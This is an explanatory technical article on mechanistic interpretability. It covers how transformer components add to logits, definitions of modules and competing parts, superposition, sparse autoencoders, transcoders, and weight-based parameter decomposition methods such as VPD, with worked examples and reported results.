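# Modules and competing components inside trained neural networks

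## What it means for a network to have competing parts

A neural network is a program made of many simple arithmetic units, and its behaviour depends on numerical settings called weights. An automatic training procedure adjusts the weights, example by example, until the network's outputs come close to those in the data. The large language models behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude contain billions of weights, and nobody decided beforehand what any one of them should do.

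This leaves open how the trained network organises its work. It might perform a single computation in which every weight slightly affects every output. Or it might contain parts with separate jobs, some of which raise the score of an output that others lower, and some of which have more influence than others. Mechanistic interpretability, which studies a network's internal computations as well as its inputs and outputs, has tools for finding out. Using them requires a rough understanding of how a network works and a careful definition of "competing parts".

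### How a transformer predicts one word

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design introduced in 2017. Suppose a transformer has to predict the next word after "The keys to the cabinet". "Are" is correct because the subject is "keys", but "is" would be correct if the nearer noun, "cabinet", were the subject.

The program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Here we can assume five tokens, one per word. For each token, the program looks up a vector, which is a long list of numbers. This vector is the starting value of the *residual stream*, the running vector at each token position that every layer of the transformer reads from and adds to.

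A layer works in two stages. In the first, several *attention heads* copy information from earlier token positions to the present one. Each head computes a "query" from the vector at the present position and a "key" from the vector at each position so far. The better a key matches the query, the more the head copies from that position. At "cabinet", a head might find a strong match at "keys" and copy the information that the subject is plural. In the second stage, an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights to get a longer list of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original length. The numbers in the longer list are the values of the layer's neurons. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe a rough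 division of labour in which attention moves and combines information across positions, while MLPs transform it and often supply stored facts.

Heads and MLPs never overwrite the stream. They only add to it, so that after the last layer

final vector = starting vector + all attention outputs + all MLP outputs.

The model then multiplies the final vector, entry by entry, with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary and adds up the products. The result is that token's *logit*, its score before the model turns scores into probabilities. Since the final vector is a sum, each logit is also a sum, with one term for each head and MLP. The *logit difference*, the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is", is a sum of the same kind. Most models also rescale the vector before this step, but for a given input that multiplies every term by the same factor. A logit difference of 2.2 makes "are"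 about nine times as probable as "is", because e^2.2 is about 9.

The matrices consist of weights, which stay the same for every text once training ends. The residual stream and the neuron values are *activations*, which the network computes afresh for each text. A claim about a network's parts can concern its weights or its activations. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) complained in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that their field had looked mainly at activations and paid little attention to how the weights produce them.

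Gradient descent sets the weights. It runs the network on real text, compares the network's probabilities with the token that came next, and calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would make that token more or less probable. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that makes the token more probable, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Training measures only how well the network predicts the next token, so it neither rewards nor penalises a network for keeping different jobs in different places.

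### Four claims

A *component* is any part of a network that a researcher singles out for study, such as a neuron, a head, a layer, or a scattered group of neurons. A *module* is a component that a researcher can disable with harm to one function and little harm to others, so the term, unlike *component*, implies a claim about what the part does. Researchers usually disable a component by *ablation*, which means replacing its contribution with zero or a typical value to see what changes.

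A *feature* is a direction in the activations that represents one property of the input or of the computation, such as "the subject is plural". (Barez and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any geometric structure in the activations that predicts a concept and affects its expression.) A *circuit* is a set of components and connections thought to produce a behaviour, such as whatever leads from "keys" to "are". In a network that chooses actions, a *subpolicy* is a component that favours actions that serve one goal. Subpolicies are of interest largely because of shard theory, which describes a trained agent as a bundle of such influences.

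The following example and its numbers are invented. A transformer has a head A that copies the number of the grammatical subject and a head B that copies the number of the nearest noun. On "The keys to the cabinet", A adds 3.0 to the logit difference in favor of "are", B subtracts 1.2, and everything else adds 0.4. The total is 2.2, so "are" is well ahead. If no other component changes in response, ablating B raises the total to 3.4, while ablating A lowers it to −0.8 and the network gets the verb wrong.

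Saying that this network has competing parts could mean any of four things: that it has separable parts, that researchers can identify them, that they push the output in opposed directions, or that they are ranked. All four appear true in the case as described, but small changes to the case would make some false while others remained true.

A network can have separable parts that nobody is able to find. Suppose A's job, subject agreement, is spread over eight heads, each of which also helps with dates and quotation marks. It is still possible to remove subject agreement and nothing else, but only by removing part of each head. A researcher who ablates whole heads one at a time will see either no effect or damage to several functions at once. Superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, makes this a practical concern.

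Parts can also be separable without opposing each other. Suppose the network had, instead of B, a head Q that tracks whether a quotation mark is open. Ablating A would harm only agreement and ablating Q would harm only punctuation. This double dissociation would be good evidence for two separate functions. But Q would raise "are" and "is" by the same amount, so it wouldn't affect the choice between them.

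Two components can also oppose each other without either ranking above the other. For example, A and B might oppose each other with equal average strength over a large set of sentences, with neither affecting the other's activity and the same number of later components reading from each. They would conflict all the time, and which one prevailed would depend on the sentence.

Opposition is easy to find if a researcher can divide the network anywhere. Head A's contribution of 3.0 is itself a sum of many smaller terms, and a researcher could sort them into a group worth 5.0 and a group worth −2.0 without showing that A contains two competing parts. Opposite signs are informative when the researcher had some independent reason to pick out the two parts, such as evidence that ablating each one harms a different function. The signs also depend on the input. In "The key to the cabinet", both nouns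 are singular, so the contributions of A and B have the same sign.

### Three senses of rank

Saying that B matters less than A could mean at least three things, and two more invented components show how they differ. C is a group of MLP neurons in an early layer that writes a signal into the residual stream. B attends to the nearest noun only if this signal is present. D, in the same layer as C, marks the text as formal prose, and forty later components use the mark.

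| Component | Adds directly to "are" minus "is" | Switches on | Later components that read from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3.0 | none | 2 |
| B | −1.2 | none | 2 |
| C | 0.0 | B | 1 |
| D | +0.1 | none | 40 |
| All others | +0.3 | | |

By size of effect on the output, A ranks highest. By power to switch another component on or off, it is C. C adds nothing to either logit itself, yet ablating it removes B's contribution and takes the total from 2.2 to 3.4, and a researcher who only compared direct contributions would have put it at the bottom. By breadth of access to the rest of the network D is far ahead, although ablating D would hardly alter the prediction for this sentence. (Access has two sides, since a component may also be able to draw on many others. The table counts only those that draw on it.)

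The architecture limits which components can switch others. Heads in the same layer all read the same input, so none of them can switch another. A component in a late layer can switch one in an earlier layer only through the output, after the model has produced a word and taken it back in as part of the text. Layer order also limits breadth of access, because only later components can read what a component has written. It does not limit the size of direct effect, since every component adds to the final vector whatever its layer. One of two opposed heads in the same layer may therefore outweigh the other every time without controlling it.

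### Where the question came from

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, the economist Herbert Simon (1962) used "hierarchy" for any system made of subsystems that have subsystems of their own, down to some lowest level. He reserved "formal hierarchy" for systems in which each subsystem has a boss, and remarked that even in human organisations this kind exists only on paper. Heads inside layers inside a network form a hierarchy in his broad sense, but this doesn't imply that any of them governs another. Simon also conceded that the choice of a lowest level is somewhat arbitrary, since an atom is elementary for one science and a complicated system for another. The choice of what to count as a component of a network is somewhat arbitrary for the same reason.

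Simon used a parable about two watchmakers to argue that we should expect complex systems to have subsystems. Each makes watches of about 1,000 parts. When the telephone rings, Tempus's half-finished watch falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds stable subassemblies of about ten parts, so he loses only a little work when interrupted. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part added, Tempus takes about four thousand times as long per watch as Hora. Simon concluded that in biological evolution, complex forms appear much faster when there are stable intermediate ones. It's doubtful how far this applies to trained networks, because gradient descent adjusts the weights of a complete network at every step rather than assembling it part by part.

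Still, Simon's general idea has lasted. Salatiello (2026), in *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, defines a modular system as one whose subsystems are strongly connected internally and weakly connected to each other. This definition is based on wiring, whereas the ablation definition of a module is based on function, and a network could satisfy one without the other.

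The functional definition of a module comes from psychology. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor listed nine marks of a module, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) sets out. The most important was informational encapsulation, meaning that a module cannot use information stored elsewhere in the mind. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two lines of equal length still look unequal after one has measured them. Fodor held that the systems for perception and language are modular, but that the central systems, for forming beliefs and for practical reasoning, are not. Later theorists such as Peter Carruthers used a looser notion of a module and argued that the whole mind is modular.

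Research on neural networks has mostly adopted another criterion from Fodor's list, selective breakdown. For example, a brain lesion can impair face recognition and leave other abilities intact. Encapsulation applies less well to neural networks. A transformer's design lets each component read everything that earlier components have written to the residual stream. If a component uses only a small part of the stream, it does so because of its trained weights.

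Competition entered with networks that researchers built for the purpose. In 1991 Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, trained several small "expert" networks side by side, together with a gating network that gives each expert *i* a share *pᵢ* of each case. Earlier systems had blended the experts' outputs *oᵢ* and compared the blend with the desired output *d*:

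E = ‖d − Σ pᵢoᵢ‖²

To reduce this error, each expert has to cancel whatever the others leave over. A change in one then alters the target for all the rest, and many experts end up working on every case. The 1991 paper instead proposed comparing each expert with the whole target:

E = Σ pᵢ‖d − oᵢ‖²

An expert now gains responsibility for a case when it does better than the weighted average and loses responsibility when it does worse. Jacobs and colleagues used a logarithmic variant that trained better in their simulations. When trained to distinguish four vowels using data from 75 speakers, these mixtures reached the target error in about half as many passes through the data as ordinary networks, with the same final accuracy. Each mixture had four or eight experts, and in every run all but two or three of them ended with a share of practically zero.

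In a companion paper, *A competitive modular connectionist architecture*, Jacobs and Jordan supplied three experts of different sizes and two tasks, identifying an object and locating it. The simplest expert always learned location, which a linear rule can solve, and one of the larger ones learned identification. In *Hierarchies of adaptive experts*, Jordan and Jacobs (1991) then let the competition split the inputs into nested regions.

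These experts compete for training cases, and the gating network then decides how much each contributes. In an ordinary transformer, opposed components contribute to the same prediction and the residual stream adds their outputs, which is closer to the blend that Jacobs and colleagues gave up. The two are only loosely alike, since a transformer trains on a different error measure and its later components take the outputs of earlier ones as input. But the comparison suggests a second way opposition could arise. If each component learns to correct the error the others leave, some will oppose the majority because the majority overshoots. B's −1.2 might reflect a bad rule about nearest nouns, or it might be a useful correction to A, and we can't tell which from the sign alone.

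### Layers and heads are divisions made by designers

Engineers set the number of expert networks in the 1991 design, and the number of layers and heads in a transformer, before training begins, so the existence of these parts does not show that training produced functional modules. Salatiello counts stacked layers as a kind of modularity, which is reasonable as a description of the engineering, and separately lists the modularity that emerges in high-performing networks. Only the emergent kind is relevant to how a trained network divides its work.

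The two divisions probably don't coincide. Sharkey and colleagues, reviewing the evidence up to early 2025, concluded that networks do not naturally decompose into neurons, heads or layers, because single neurons and single heads respond to several unrelated things, and some representations appear to extend over more than one layer. Even parts that designers intend as specialists may specialise in something other than a subject or a skill. Modern mixture-of-experts models, descendants of the 1991 systems, send each token to a few of many experts. *EMO* (2026) describes a model of this type trained so that all tokens from one document draw on a shared pool of experts. The resulting groups of experts lined up with subject areas, which the paper contrasts with specialisation in surface patterns of tokens.

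Functional groups can also form without being designed. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) identified the neurons that matter most to tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning in six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters. The four sets lay largely in the same middle and late layers, with some language neurons in early layers too, but they consisted mostly of different neurons. Disrupting the neurons important for one task lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain and 2.5% on tasks in other domains. GPT-2, a much older and weaker model that could not do the reasoning tasks, is also a transformer with layers and heads, but it showed only a split between language and everything else.

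## Choosing between neurons, attention heads and features

Before researchers can ablate part of a network or measure its effect, they have to decide what counts as one part. Han and colleagues chose neurons and sorted them into sets. Other studies use attention heads or features, and researchers have to train a second network to find the features. The choice can change the result, because a function that seems spread over a hundred neurons may depend on a single direction in the activations.

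Identifying neurons and attention heads requires no extra training. Two laboratories that study the same model will find the same heads, and the contributions of the model's components add up exactly to each logit.

A neuron or head is often polysemantic, meaning that it serves several functions, so ablating it harms them all. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that many neurons in the early layers of the image classifier InceptionV1 each detect one thing, such as a curve, but that such neurons seem to be rare in large language models.

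The residual stream doesn't have neurons in the usual sense, because the network doesn't apply a nonlinear function to each of its entries separately, as it does to the value of each neuron. Elhage and colleagues explain that one could rotate such a space, adjust the matrices around it to match, and get a network with identical outputs but entirely different entries. It is therefore pointless to ask what entry 212 of the stream stands for, and a researcher studying the stream has to look for directions in it.

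### Three features in two dimensions

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, which a network achieves by giving its features overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in a very small network. Its input is a list *x* of feature values, most of them zero. A matrix *W* compresses the list into a shorter vector *h*, and the same matrix, transposed, reads the values back out:

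h = Wx  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged, and *b* is a list of adjustable constants. Each column of *W* is the direction that represents one feature.

For three equally important features and two dimensions, the best arrangement in superposition is an equilateral triangle, with directions 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0)  w₂ = (−½, √3/2)  w₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

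To read a feature, the network multiplies *h* by that feature's direction, entry by entry, and adds up the products. The sum is 1 when a direction is multiplied by itself and −0.5, the cosine of 120 degrees, when it is multiplied by either of the others. The readings below assume that *b* is zero and that an active feature has the value 1.

| Active features | Stored vector | Readings of 1, 2 and 3 | After ReLU |
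|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (½, √3/2) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the false readings of the other two are negative, so ReLU removes them and recovery is perfect. When two are active, each gets 1 from itself and −0.5 from the other, so both read as 0.5. When all three are active, they cancel out and each reads as 0.

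How well this arrangement stores three features depends on how often they are active together. Suppose each is active with probability *p*, independently of the others. The total squared error is 0.5 when two are active and 3 when all three are, which averages to 1.5p² + 1.5p³. The alternative is to give features 1 and 2 a dimension each, drop feature 3, and always guess its average value, which produces an average error of p(1 − p). If each feature is active 5% of the time, the triangle's error is 0.0039 and the alternative's is 0.0475, about twelve times as much. The errors are equal at *p* = 1/3, and dropping a feature is better when *p* is higher.

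Most features of text are probably far rarer than one in three, since few sentences are about base64 code or the Eiffel Tower. The ReLU is also necessary. Elhage and colleagues show that a purely linear network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions, because it cannot discard the negative readings.

A network may leave out some features even when they are sparse. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reran the model with 32 features and 8 dimensions, each feature absent 95% of the time and each 10% less important than the one before. The trained network represented 22 features well and dropped the ten least important. It's uncertain how much of this carries over to language models. The toy networks learn to copy synthetic data whose features the researchers chose, and Sharkey and colleagues consider it an open question whether the superposition hypothesis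 is true or merely useful.

### Sparse autoencoders

If features outnumber dimensions, nobody can list them by going through the dimensions one at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used one to extract a large number of readable features from a transformer with a single layer. It has two steps, an encoder and a decoder:

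z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)  ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here *h* is an activation vector from the network under study, *z* contains a strength for each dictionary entry, and the columns of W_dec are the entries' directions. Training runs over activations from a large body of text and adjusts the autoencoder to reduce

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term is the squared distance between the original activation and the rewritten one. This term alone would not produce readable features, because a large dictionary can reproduce *h* in many ways. The second term adds up the strengths, which penalizes using many entries at once, and the constant λ sets how much accuracy training will give up for sparsity. Counting the active entries would be a more direct penalty, but the count doesn't change when a strength changes slightly, so gradient descent couldn't reduce it. Researchers also usually fix the length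 of every entry's direction at 1. Otherwise, as Barez and colleagues explain, training could lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions, without making *z* sparser.

The penalty makes the estimated strengths too low. If a single entry accounts for an activation of true strength *a*, training chooses the estimate *z* that minimises (a − z)² + λz, which is z = a − λ/2. TopK autoencoders avoid this bias by dropping the penalty and keeping only the *k* largest strengths, with *k* often between 32 and 150.

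Superposition can distort the strengths less evenly. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives a theoretical example in which three features have true strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, but the autoencoder outputs 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The strongest feature looks weaker than the first, and the third is missing. The strengths in an SAE may therefore not show which of two competing features is stronger.

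### Transcoders

An SAE describes the activations at one place in a network without showing how the network computed them. A transcoder imitates the computation. It takes the input *x* of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output *y* by way of a sparse layer:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)  ŷ = W_dec z + b_dec

L = ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The loss has almost the same form as before, but the target is now the MLP's output rather than the transcoder's own input. Each transcoder feature therefore has one direction it responds to in the input and another it adds to the output. In "The keys to the cabinet", a feature might respond to the plural subject and add a direction that makes "are" more likely. An SAE trained on the MLP's output might find the second direction but couldn't link it to the first.

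Barez and colleagues report that transcoders perform at least as well as SAEs on MLPs. However, a transcoder only approximates an MLP's outputs, and it could compute them differently from the MLP. The survey describes an 18-layer transformer in which researchers replaced all the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can also add to the MLP outputs of later layers. The model's top prediction stayed the same on only about half of the prompts. To build attribution graphs, which trace how features led to the model's answer to one prompt, researchers add a correction at each layer and freeze the attention patterns. The resulting model matches the original exactly on that prompt, but partly because of the corrections.

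### How features depend on the autoencoder

Enlarging the dictionary changes its existing entries. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites an entry for base64 text that became three entries in a larger dictionary, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII. Leask and colleagues studied such splitting in eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 entries, by moving entries from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. The smaller SAE's error fell if it had lacked the information in the added entry, and rose if the entry duplicated information it already had. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) summarises the result as showing that when a dictionary doubles in size, only a third of the larger dictionary's entries represent new concepts.

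The other two thirds represent old concepts more sparsely, and the triangle shows why training favours this. When features 1 and 2 are both active, the stored vector (½, √3/2) has length 1. A dictionary with the three true directions needs two entries at strength 1 to reconstruct it, at a penalty of 2λ. Adding a fourth entry in the direction of this vector reduces the penalty to λ and keeps the reconstruction just as accurate, although the network has only three features. A large dictionary may likewise contain an entry for "blue square" instead of one for "blue" and one for "square". When Leask and colleagues trained another SAE on the dictionary, it split an entry for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others.

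A general entry can also fail to respond to particular cases that it should cover. In a small model trained on children's stories, Bussmann and colleagues found an entry that responded to female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a larger dictionary, "Lily" had its own entry, and the general entry no longer responded to it. A researcher who ablated the general entry and saw no effect on "Lily" might wrongly conclude that the model processes the name separately. Bussmann and colleagues address this by training nested dictionaries, in which the smaller dictionaries must reconstruct the activations without the additional entries of the larger ones. This reduces the number of such failures but makes reconstruction slightly worse.

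Two autoencoders can learn different features even if they differ only in the random seed used to start training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, matched the entries of such autoencoders. They counted an entry as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its match (1 means the same direction). On an MLP of Pythia 160M, a small research model, two dictionaries of about 33,000 entries shared 42% of them. On Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of 131,000 entries shared 30%. Across nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of entries appeared in only one run.

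Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more overlap between runs than Paulo and Belrose did. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 entries, on a middle layer of GPT-2. About 52.2% of entries reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 9.8% reappeared in at most 5%. On average, an entry had about a 75% chance of reappearing in another run, which is the figure comparable to Paulo and Belrose's 42%. Some of the gap probably comes from the smaller dictionary and from a looser test that compared only decoder directions.

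The entries that vary between runs also seem to matter less. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing many unstable entries had only a modest effect on GPT-2's predictions, whereas removing far fewer stable ones did more damage. Unstable entries from different runs also lay in much the same subspace, as if each run had picked different directions within it. This instability is therefore less of a problem for a researcher who treats the whole subspace as one component than for one who wants to ablate a single entry. Autoencoders with the original sum-of-strengths penalty were much more stable (81.0% stable entries and 0.3% unstable), but they captured only 83.3% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89.2% for TopK.

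A readable label doesn't show that a feature is something the network learned. The same study trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few of their entries were stable, yet automatically generated explanations of them could still score well.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

The remaining 10.8% of the variance contains more than noise. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) defines an SAE's error as the activation minus its reconstruction, and hypothesises that a significant part of this error is "dark matter", regular features that the dictionary has missed. As evidence, Sharkey and colleagues cite the finding that a linear formula can predict much of the error from the original activation. They also cite 2024 experiments that put reconstructions back into the model. With a dictionary of 16 million entries inserted, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10%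 of its compute. GPT-2 Small lost 10% of its performance with autoencoders trained on data for the task at hand, and 40% with autoencoders trained on general text.

A small error in an SAE's reconstruction of the activations can hide a large conflict. Suppose that in "The keys to the cabinet" some of the SAE's features add 3.1 to the logit difference, others subtract 1.6, and the reconstruction error adds the remaining 0.7. That 0.7 might come from one missing feature, or from two that contribute 2.7 and −2.0. If there are two, the SAE's features leave out a conflict about as large as the one they show.

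It makes sense to begin with heads and whole MLPs, and to move on to features when ablating a head or neuron harms several functions at once. If the property of interest is known in advance, Barez and colleagues suggest that supervised tools may be more reliable, such as a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect that property in the activations. Otherwise the researcher can train a dictionary or download one. Training can take a lot of compute. The cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 9B, a mid-sized open model from Google, took about 3,844 hours on an H100 graphics processor. The dictionary's reconstruction error should be included in every sum as a separate component. A finding about features is more convincing if it holds across several dictionary sizes and seeds, but downloaded dictionaries may not provide a second seed. Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that every autoencoder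 in Gemma Scope, its public collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed.

### Shared neurons and separate functions

If features share neurons, removing neurons can't remove one feature and spare the rest. This doesn't rule out modules, but neither of the triangle's two dimensions is one. Ablating the first dimension removes feature 1 but also lowers the readings of features 2 and 3 from 1 to 0.75. Ablating the second leaves feature 1 intact, but features 2 and 3 then both read as 0.25 whichever of them is active, which makes them indistinguishable to the network.

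If the researcher instead sets the third column of *W* to zero, feature 3 disappears. Features 1 and 2 read as well as before or better, because feature 1 no longer drops to 0.5 when feature 3 occurs with it. Dividing the network by columns therefore gives three modules in two dimensions. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) treats these columns as the toy network's true mechanisms, because the network uses each column only when the corresponding feature is active. Its method splits a network's weights into such pieces, called parameter components.

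A network can lack superposition and still not be modular. Each feature could have its own neuron while all of these neurons fed into a single neuron in the next layer, and ablating that neuron would harm every function.

Superposition can also look like competition. In the triangle, activating feature 1 lowers the reading of feature 2 from 1 to 0.5, just as a component that suppressed feature 2 would, but the effect is a by-product of how the features are stored. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues tended to put features that never occur together in opposite directions, where the overlap does the least harm. A researcher who activates two such features at once will see a conflict that does not occur on the network's normal inputs. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) consider interference in the weights a central obstacle to moving from explaining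 single answers to explaining the whole network.

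## Splitting the weights into components

Feature dictionaries describe a network's activations rather than the weights that produce them. A transcoder approximates an MLP, but it has its own weights and may compute the same output in a different way. Some researchers therefore divide the network's own weights into pieces. The original architecture can run with any selection of these pieces as its weights.

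In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) found transcoders that did compute differently from the MLPs they replaced. They replaced all four MLPs of a small language model with transcoders trained to preserve the model's final predictions. One group was trained only on clean activations from the original model. On clean activations, the best of this group raised the model's loss (a measure of how badly it predicts the next token) by 0.18, from 2.71. When each transcoder instead received activations containing the errors of earlier ones, the loss rose by about 2.9 to 3.5. A second group, trained on activations with errors, did badly on clean ones, apparently because it had learned to compensate for those errors. Accurate copies of the MLPs would have performed similarly on both kinds of activations.

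### Rank-one pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues proposed a method called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD, from "adVersarial"). It writes each weight matrix as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each product uvᵀ is a rank-one matrix. It takes the dot product of the input vector with v and outputs u times that number, so it responds to only one direction in the input and produces output along only one direction. Δ is the part of W that these pieces leave out. There can be more pieces than W has rows or columns, which allows the method to separate functions stored in superposition. Bushnaq and colleagues call the pieces subcomponents, because a full parameter component may combine several of them from different matrices.

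For example, take this two-by-two matrix, with a semicolon between its rows:

[3, 1; 1, 3] = [2, 2; 2, 2] + [1, −1; −1, 1]

The first piece has u = (2, 2) and v = (1, 1). The second has u = v = (1, −1). For the input (1, 1), the first piece computes 1 + 1 = 2 and outputs (4, 4), the full answer. The second computes 1 − 1 = 0 and contributes nothing. Only the first piece matters for this input, whereas all four original weights matter, because setting any of them to zero would change the answer.

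The same matrix can also be split into its columns, [3, 0; 1, 0] + [0, 1; 0, 3].

| Input | Piece 1 | Piece 2 | Column 1 | Column 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (4, 4) | (0, 0) | (3, 1) | (1, 3) | (4, 4) |
| (1, −1) | (0, 0) | (2, −2) | (3, 1) | (−1, −3) | (2, −2) |
| (1, 0) | (2, 2) | (1, −1) | (3, 1) | (0, 0) | (3, 1) |

If the network only receives (1, 1) and (1, −1), the first split is better, because each input needs one piece instead of two. If it only receives (1, 0) and (0, 1), the columns are better for the same reason. A decomposition therefore always depends on a body of text as well as on the weights.

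### Four requirements

VPD trains the pieces to meet four requirements:

1. The pieces add up to the original weights.
2. Each input needs as few of them as possible.
3. Any set that includes the needed pieces gives the original output.
4. Each piece is as simple as possible.

Including Δ makes the first true by definition, and a penalty keeps Δ small. For the second, a separate network takes the model's activations as input and gives each piece, at each token, a causal importance *g* between 0 and 1. The training procedure then multiplies the piece by

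m = g + (1 − g)r

where *r* can be any number from 0 to 1. A piece with g = 1 always stays at full strength, while a piece with g = 0 can have any strength from zero to full. Training reduces the difference between this masked model's output and the original output. It also reduces the sum of gᵖ over all pieces and tokens, with an exponent *p* that falls from 2 to 0.4 so that the sum comes closer to a plain count of needed pieces. In the two-by-two example, the input (1, 1) should give the first piece an importance of 1 and the second an importance of 0.

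Under the third requirement, an input can need two pieces even if they cancel each other. Suppose we add [5, 0; 0, 0] and [−5, 0; 0, 0] to the example. All four pieces still add up to W, and removing both new ones changes nothing. But removing only one of them changes the first entry of the output by 5 when the input is (1, 1), so by VPD's standard this input needs both. This is useful in a search for competing components, because a test that only removed the two together would miss their opposition.

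The third requirement also rules out lookup tables. One could invent a separate piece for every training text, choose its weights to give the right output for that text, and declare it the only piece needed. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that this would reproduce the model's outputs perfectly without revealing how the model computes them. The table fails the requirement because the pieces for other texts would spoil the output whenever the mask left them on.

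A rank-one piece can still do two jobs. If two unrelated pieces write to the same direction u, their sum u(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ also has rank one, and merging them never increases the number of needed pieces. VPD therefore adds a penalty that grows like n log₂(1 + n) for a piece needed at n tokens. The penalty is about 9,967 for one piece needed at 1,000 tokens, but about 8,969 in total for two pieces needed at 500 tokens each, so training favours keeping them separate. The penalty was added partly because some pieces seemed to do one job when their reading was strongly positive and an unrelated one when it was strongly negative.

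### Searching for the most damaging ablations

Nobody can test every value of *r* for thousands of pieces. Testing random values takes much less compute, but it tends to miss rare combinations that cause large errors. Suppose 100 pieces have been judged unneeded, and 50 of them each add 0.1 to a logit while the other 50 each subtract 0.1. With random values of *r*, the error has a standard deviation of only about 0.29, because most of the changes cancel. Keeping all the positive pieces and removing all the negative ones gives an error of 5.

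VPD searches for such combinations by gradient ascent, moving each value of *r* in the direction that increases the difference between the masked and original outputs. It sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. During training, VPD takes three of these steps per batch of text and carries the values over to the next batch. Training also adjusts the pieces and their importances to reduce this difference.

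An unrestricted search would be too strict. In a network with superposition, functions that an input doesn't use still contribute a little interference, and the 100 pieces above could be contributing only that. Bushnaq and colleagues would not want to count such pieces as needed. When they test a finished decomposition, they therefore make the search use the same value of *r* for a given piece across a whole batch of texts, so that it mostly finds faults that recur from text to text. They haven't settled how much robustness is enough.

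### Two earlier methods

VPD had two predecessors, both from 2025.

| Method | Pieces | Estimate of which pieces an input needs | Ablations during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution-based (APD) | Full-size sets of weights | Gradients | All but the top *k* pieces removed |
| Stochastic (SPD) | Rank-one matrices | A small trained network for each piece | Random strengths |
| Adversarial (VPD) | Rank-one matrices | One trained transformer for all pieces | Random and most damaging strengths |

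*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* describes three problems with the attribution-based method. Each piece took up as much memory as the whole network. The researcher had to choose in advance *k*, the number of pieces an input needs, and the method found the known mechanisms of toy networks only within a narrow range of settings. The method relied on gradients, which are often a poor guide to the effect of removing a piece entirely.

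SPD addressed all three but was tested only on toy networks, and later work extended it only to a single layer of GPT-2 Small. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained a decomposition without the adversarial search, they found combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces whose ablation made predictions worse than random. The random ablations had not exposed this failure.

### Results on a small language model

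Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a transformer they had trained on part of the Pile, a large collection of text. The model had four layers, six attention heads per layer and 67 million weights. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into as many as 38,912 pieces. Only about 10,000 of these had any appreciable importance, and the model needed an average of 205 of them per token, or 2.1%.

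| Pieces in use (without Δ) | Loss | Share of training after which the original model had this loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded pieces at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Needed pieces only | 2.94 | 12% |

The needed pieces alone predict text about as well as the original model did after 12% of its training. Removing the wrong pieces can also change the model's behaviour drastically. Bushnaq and colleagues measured this change by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search, 3.8 after 80 and 40.2 after 320, so the third requirement holds only against a fairly weak search.

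VPD gave a lower loss than transcoders trained in the usual way, to reproduce each MLP's output, when both used the same number of active parts. This held for three ways of counting the parts. The advantage disappeared when the transcoders were also trained on the model's final predictions. Under the conditions they were trained in, the best transcoders increased the loss less than VPD did, by about 0.23 against 0.42 in one comparison. But VPD's increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 in every condition, while the transcoders' increase grew sharply when the conditions changed. This stability is better evidence than the lower loss that VPD's decomposition is faithful.

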